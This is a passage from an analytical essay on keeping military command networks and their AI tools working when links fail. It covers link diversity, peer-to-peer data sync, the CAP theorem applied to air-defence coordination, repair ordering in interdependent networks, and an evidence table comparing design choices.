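Suppose a satellite terminal is out of service 5 per cent of the time. Two terminals that fail independently are both out 0.25 per cent of the time. But if faults in the provider's core network cause four of those five percentage points, two terminals from that provider are both out about 4 per cent of the time, so the second terminal cuts downtime by only about a fifth. Two links through one provider are therefore little better than one, as Ukrainian units with spare Starlink dishes would have found during the July 2025 outage.

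The US Army plans its communications using a method called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. In *Beyond SATCOM*, Logan and Heck (2026) warn that relying too heavily on commercial satellite links creates single points of failure. They recommend ready-made kits that combine several kinds of radio, a low-bandwidth satellite link and a cellular connection. Such a kit protects against a fault in one carrier, but only if the links do not share a less visible dependency.

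Two networks from different companies could still stop together if both needed the same satellite signal, power supply or cloud region. In *6G Resilience*, a white paper on the next generation of mobile networks, Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) point out that mobile networks rely on satellite navigation signals to keep their clocks aligned. They recommend diversity in computing, energy and timing as well as in radio.

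Using diverse communication links adds weight, cost, training and encryption keys, and each extra network gives an intruder another possible way in. The backup links may also carry much less data, so the platform has to remain useful when it can send only short text messages.

Logan and Heck call radios the most reliable means of command when communications are degraded. Their evidence comes from exercises and training with African partners, and they give no failure rates. But Ukrainians listened in on Russian units that fell back on civilian radios in February 2026. Encrypted military radios would have been harder to listen in on, but an enemy can still jam them or locate them with a direction-finder. A different carrier therefore helps only if soldiers can use it safely where the main one has failed.

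### Local copies of data and models

If two units can exchange data only through a server, losing the server cuts them off from each other even when they are within radio range. Peer-to-peer synchronization avoids this. A scout's tablet stores a report and passes it to any device in range, which keeps a copy and passes it on. When two devices reconnect, each sends the other any missing data. A report can therefore reach a gun crew one device at a time, even if the whole route is never connected at once.

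On 13 July 2026 the software company Ditto announced that the Marine Corps would evaluate its peer-to-peer system, which runs over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile radios, according to ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking*. Project Dynamis is the Marine Corps' part of the Pentagon's effort to connect the services. The evaluation was only starting, so there were no results yet on how well the system works under jamming.

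An earlier Dynamis trial took place at five sites from 3 to 20 March. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes a self-healing mesh network that kept connectivity from being a single point of failure, and the team's work on ways for lower-level units to use Maven's data over poor links. It gives no figures for how much data arrived when links failed. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that it is hard to find out whether the Marines cut off cloud access in any of their tests.

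Local copies of AI models let a unit keep analysing its own sensor data when its links fail. But a model in a vehicle has less computing power and less data than one in a data centre. Defense One reports that Anthropic has argued against the use of its models in battle partly because they may invent missing information. Each copy becomes outdated while it is offline, and an enemy who captures a device may get the data on it. Identical copies still make the same mistakes.

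Some officers have treated the cloud as indispensable. Colonel Jason Quinter, who then led Dynamis, said in 2024 that the Pentagon's plan would not succeed without the cloud. The two views are compatible if units use the cloud when they can reach it but can do their most urgent work without it. The difficulty arises when separate copies change at the same time.

### Why separated copies cannot always agree

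Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002) that no shared data store can always be both consistent and available during a partition. They call a store consistent if it behaves like a single copy, so anyone who reads a value after a change is complete gets that change or a later one. They call it available if every working node that receives a request eventually answers it.

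The proof imagines a store that has both properties and a partition that divides its nodes into two groups:

1. A user in one group changes a value from "old" to "new". The store is available, so it completes the change even though no message reaches the other group.
2. A user in the other group then asks for the value. The store must answer again.
3. The nodes in that group have received nothing, so to them the situation is the same as if nobody had changed the value. They answer "old", and the store is not consistent.

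Clocks make this limit less damaging, though better software cannot remove it. Without a clock, a node cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. If each node has a timer and knows the longest time a message can take, it can wait that long for an up-to-date answer and use its old copy only when a message has been lost.

An army under attack cannot rule out network partitions, but it can choose whether each function should favour consistency or availability while a partition lasts. The store can be both consistent and available the rest of the time. People often summarise the CAP theorem as a choice of any two from consistency, availability and partition tolerance, which University of Washington's *The CAP theorem* calls the usual misinterpretation.

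For example, two air-defence units, East and West, might share a record of which unit is engaging which aircraft. East holds the master copy, and each unit claims an aircraft in the record before firing. Then the link between them fails, and both see the same aircraft.

In a design that puts consistency first, a unit can fire only after the master copy confirms its claim, so East can fire but West has to wait. If the aircraft is beyond East's range, neither unit engages it. In a design that puts availability first, each unit relies on its own copy. Both copies list the aircraft as unclaimed, so both units may fire at it.

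The better design depends on the situation. Suppose 16 enemy aircraft approach, each unit has eight missiles, and each missile has a 70 per cent chance of a hit:

| Rule while the link is down | Aircraft hit on average |
|---|---|
| Only East fires | 5.6 |
| Each unit picks eight aircraft at random | 9.2 |
| Each unit takes the eight in its own half of the sky | 11.2 |

Against a large raid, waiting is worse than risking two missiles on one aircraft. But if one aircraft is friendly and East learns this after the link fails, West's data will still list it as hostile. In that case, a rule that makes West wait could save the crew.

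Dividing the sky in advance gives the best result in the table because neither unit needs to know what the other is doing. But if 12 of the 16 aircraft come through one half, the unit defending it runs out of missiles, and the average falls to 8.4. Agreed rules can replace communication only in situations their authors foresaw.

Gilbert and Lynch also describe how to make copies of data consistent again. A central node numbers every change and keeps sending it until all the other nodes have confirmed it, so nodes stop returning outdated answers within a set time after the links recover. That guarantee assumes that messages arrive within a known time. The assumption fails if hundreds of units reconnect at once and fill a queue, as Amazon's machines did in 2025.

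### Labels for age and source, and quarantine

A platform can label each report with the time of the observation and the sensor that made it. The map can then fade old positions, mark areas that no sensor covers, and show when two reports came from one source. The labels take up little bandwidth, but they need accurate clocks. If a clock is wrong by a minute, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour appears more than 800 metres from its true position. Too many warnings can also clutter a screen until staff ignore them.

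The frozen charts in the Ohio control room in 2003 show why such labels are needed, but Fan and colleagues' experiments showed that an AI model also has to learn in training how to use them. AI agents had the most trouble noticing partial messages, so a label should also state how much data a message ought to contain.

Quarantine, as in the NGC2 exercise, cuts off suspect software instead of marking suspect data. The main danger is that automatic disconnection removes many healthy parts at once, as it did in the Spanish grid and at Amazon in 2025. Amazon's remedy, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, would also suit a command platform. Its designers could let the software isolate one application without approval but require a person to approve isolating any more.

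### Repairing in the right order

After a partial collapse, the order of repairs can decide whether the network recovers. Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2015), in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, modelled crews who repair failed nodes while a cascade is still spreading between two networks. The crews repair a pair of nodes that depend on each other, one in each network, only if both border the group of working nodes in their own networks. A node repaired anywhere else is still cut off from that group, so it fails again at the next stage.

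In one example, every node has five links. Without repairs, the standard equations predict collapse if less than about 47 per cent of the attacked network survives. If crews repair each eligible pair with a probability of one half per stage, this threshold falls to about 39 per cent. The networks recover completely with 39.2 per cent surviving but collapse with 39.1 per cent. The model assumes that repairs begin at once and that the enemy does not strike again, so a real force should expect less benefit from repairs.

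Crews can also add links instead of repairing nodes. In *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018) reconnect isolated groups to the main one with a given probability, and find that this helps most in networks with few links. A crew could do this by sending a relay drone to a company that has lost contact. Valdez and colleagues note that the final collapse is still sudden under this strategy, though the drop is smaller.

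Gong, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The healing strategy by prioritizing minimum degree against localized attacks*, simulated an attack on one area of two interdependent grids and added short links between surviving neighbours of failed nodes. With a healing rate of 5 per cent, an average of 47 per cent of nodes stayed in the mutual giant component when the least-connected neighbours got new links first, compared with 41 per cent when neighbours were chosen at random and 34 per cent when the best-connected came first.

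An extra link hardly helps a hub, which already has many routes, but it can keep a node with only one remaining link from dropping out. Schneider and colleagues' advice to start with hubs does not conflict with this, because it concerns autonomy, which protects a hub from the loss of its partner in a way that extra links cannot.

Servers and power also have to come back in the right order. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) models a city whose hospitals, banks and water system need both electricity and a data centre's computing. The table gives the fraction of the city's normal functions that work under three ways of allocating scarce power.

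| Power available | Data centre first | Data centre low on a fixed list | Share adjusted to conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

When power is very short, a data centre that is supplied first takes all of it, leaving no other service with the power to use its computing. With more power, the data centre is worth supplying early because so many services need it. The study leaves out batteries and generators, and its researchers chose how strongly each service depends on the others, so only the general pattern is likely to apply elsewhere. For a command platform, that pattern suggests restoring radios, sensors and local command posts before the large AI servers if there is not enough power for all of them.

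In the Chinese simulation of a command network, repairing the most important nodes first worked better than repairing nodes at random. According to Di Muro and colleagues' result, an important node is not worth repairing until something working can connect to it. According to Zheng and Yang's, a node's importance also changes as supplies recover.

These plans will work only if people have practised them. Logan and Heck recommend periods in which units may use only radios, and twice-yearly tests in which an opposing team jams and attacks the network while staff keep command going. Staff should record each problem and test the remedy in the next exercise. Such tests take time from other training and may make a unit look worse than one that trains with perfect links. Logan and Heck say that units trained under poor conditions consistently do better, though they publish no comparison. The civil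 cases support them, since crews in Italy and Ukraine could fall back on manual work, while Amazon's engineers had no established procedure.

### What one shared picture does better

Dividing a platform into separate parts can limit a cascade, but the separation can cause other failures. In Ohio in 2003, the regional coordinator, FirstEnergy and a neighbouring company each had only some of the information about the failing lines. A shared, current view of the grid could have shown the danger in time to act.

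Contradictory information can be as dangerous as missing information. If an artillery unit's map shows a clear path for a rocket and an aviation unit's map shows a helicopter in it, somebody has to notice the difference before the rocket is fired. The U.S. Marine Corps says that in the March trial, sharing rocket flight paths digitally among Marine, Navy and Army systems cut the time needed to keep aircraft clear by up to 80 per cent. That figure is the Marines' own best case, but the time was clearly saved because nobody had to pass each path along by hand.

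Forbidding data sharing to prevent cascades would make the network safer when its links fail, which is rare, but it would give up these benefits, and the ability to check one sensor against another, every day. A better compromise is to share data while the links work and ensure that the most urgent decisions can be made without it. This still leaves gaps and contradictions during an attack, and the air-defence example shows that some are unavoidable.

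The table lists each design choice with the evidence for or against it. A dash means that none of the evidence described so far tests the choice directly.

| Choice | Theory and simulation | Laboratory experiments | Civil systems | War and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local autonomy | for: a well-chosen 10% of nodes prevents sudden collapse | for: weakly coupled films change gradually | for: wind turbines ran on without their links | mixed: Iraqi guns kept firing but could not stop the bombing |
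| Planned partition | for: tested on models of power grids | – | mixed: Italy's unplanned island failed | – |
| Diverse links | for, if the links fail independently | for: a second route rescued groups of AI agents | for: wind farms without a backup waited for weeks | mixed: some substitutes for Starlink exposed their users |
| Local copies | limit: separated copies cannot always agree | against: identical models repeat errors | for: running servers survived Amazon's outage | untested: the Marines are evaluating one system |
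| Labels for age and source | for: timers can limit stale answers | mixed: a model must also train on late data | for: frozen charts misled operators in Ohio | – |
| Quarantine | – | – | against: automatic disconnection spread the Spanish blackout | unclear: one case at Fort Irwin, with no published outcome |
| Ordered repair | for: work outwards from the surviving core | – | for: Amazon recovered by limiting requests | – |
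| Practice without the platform | – | – | for: crews restored power by hand | limited: Army trainers recommend it but give no figures |
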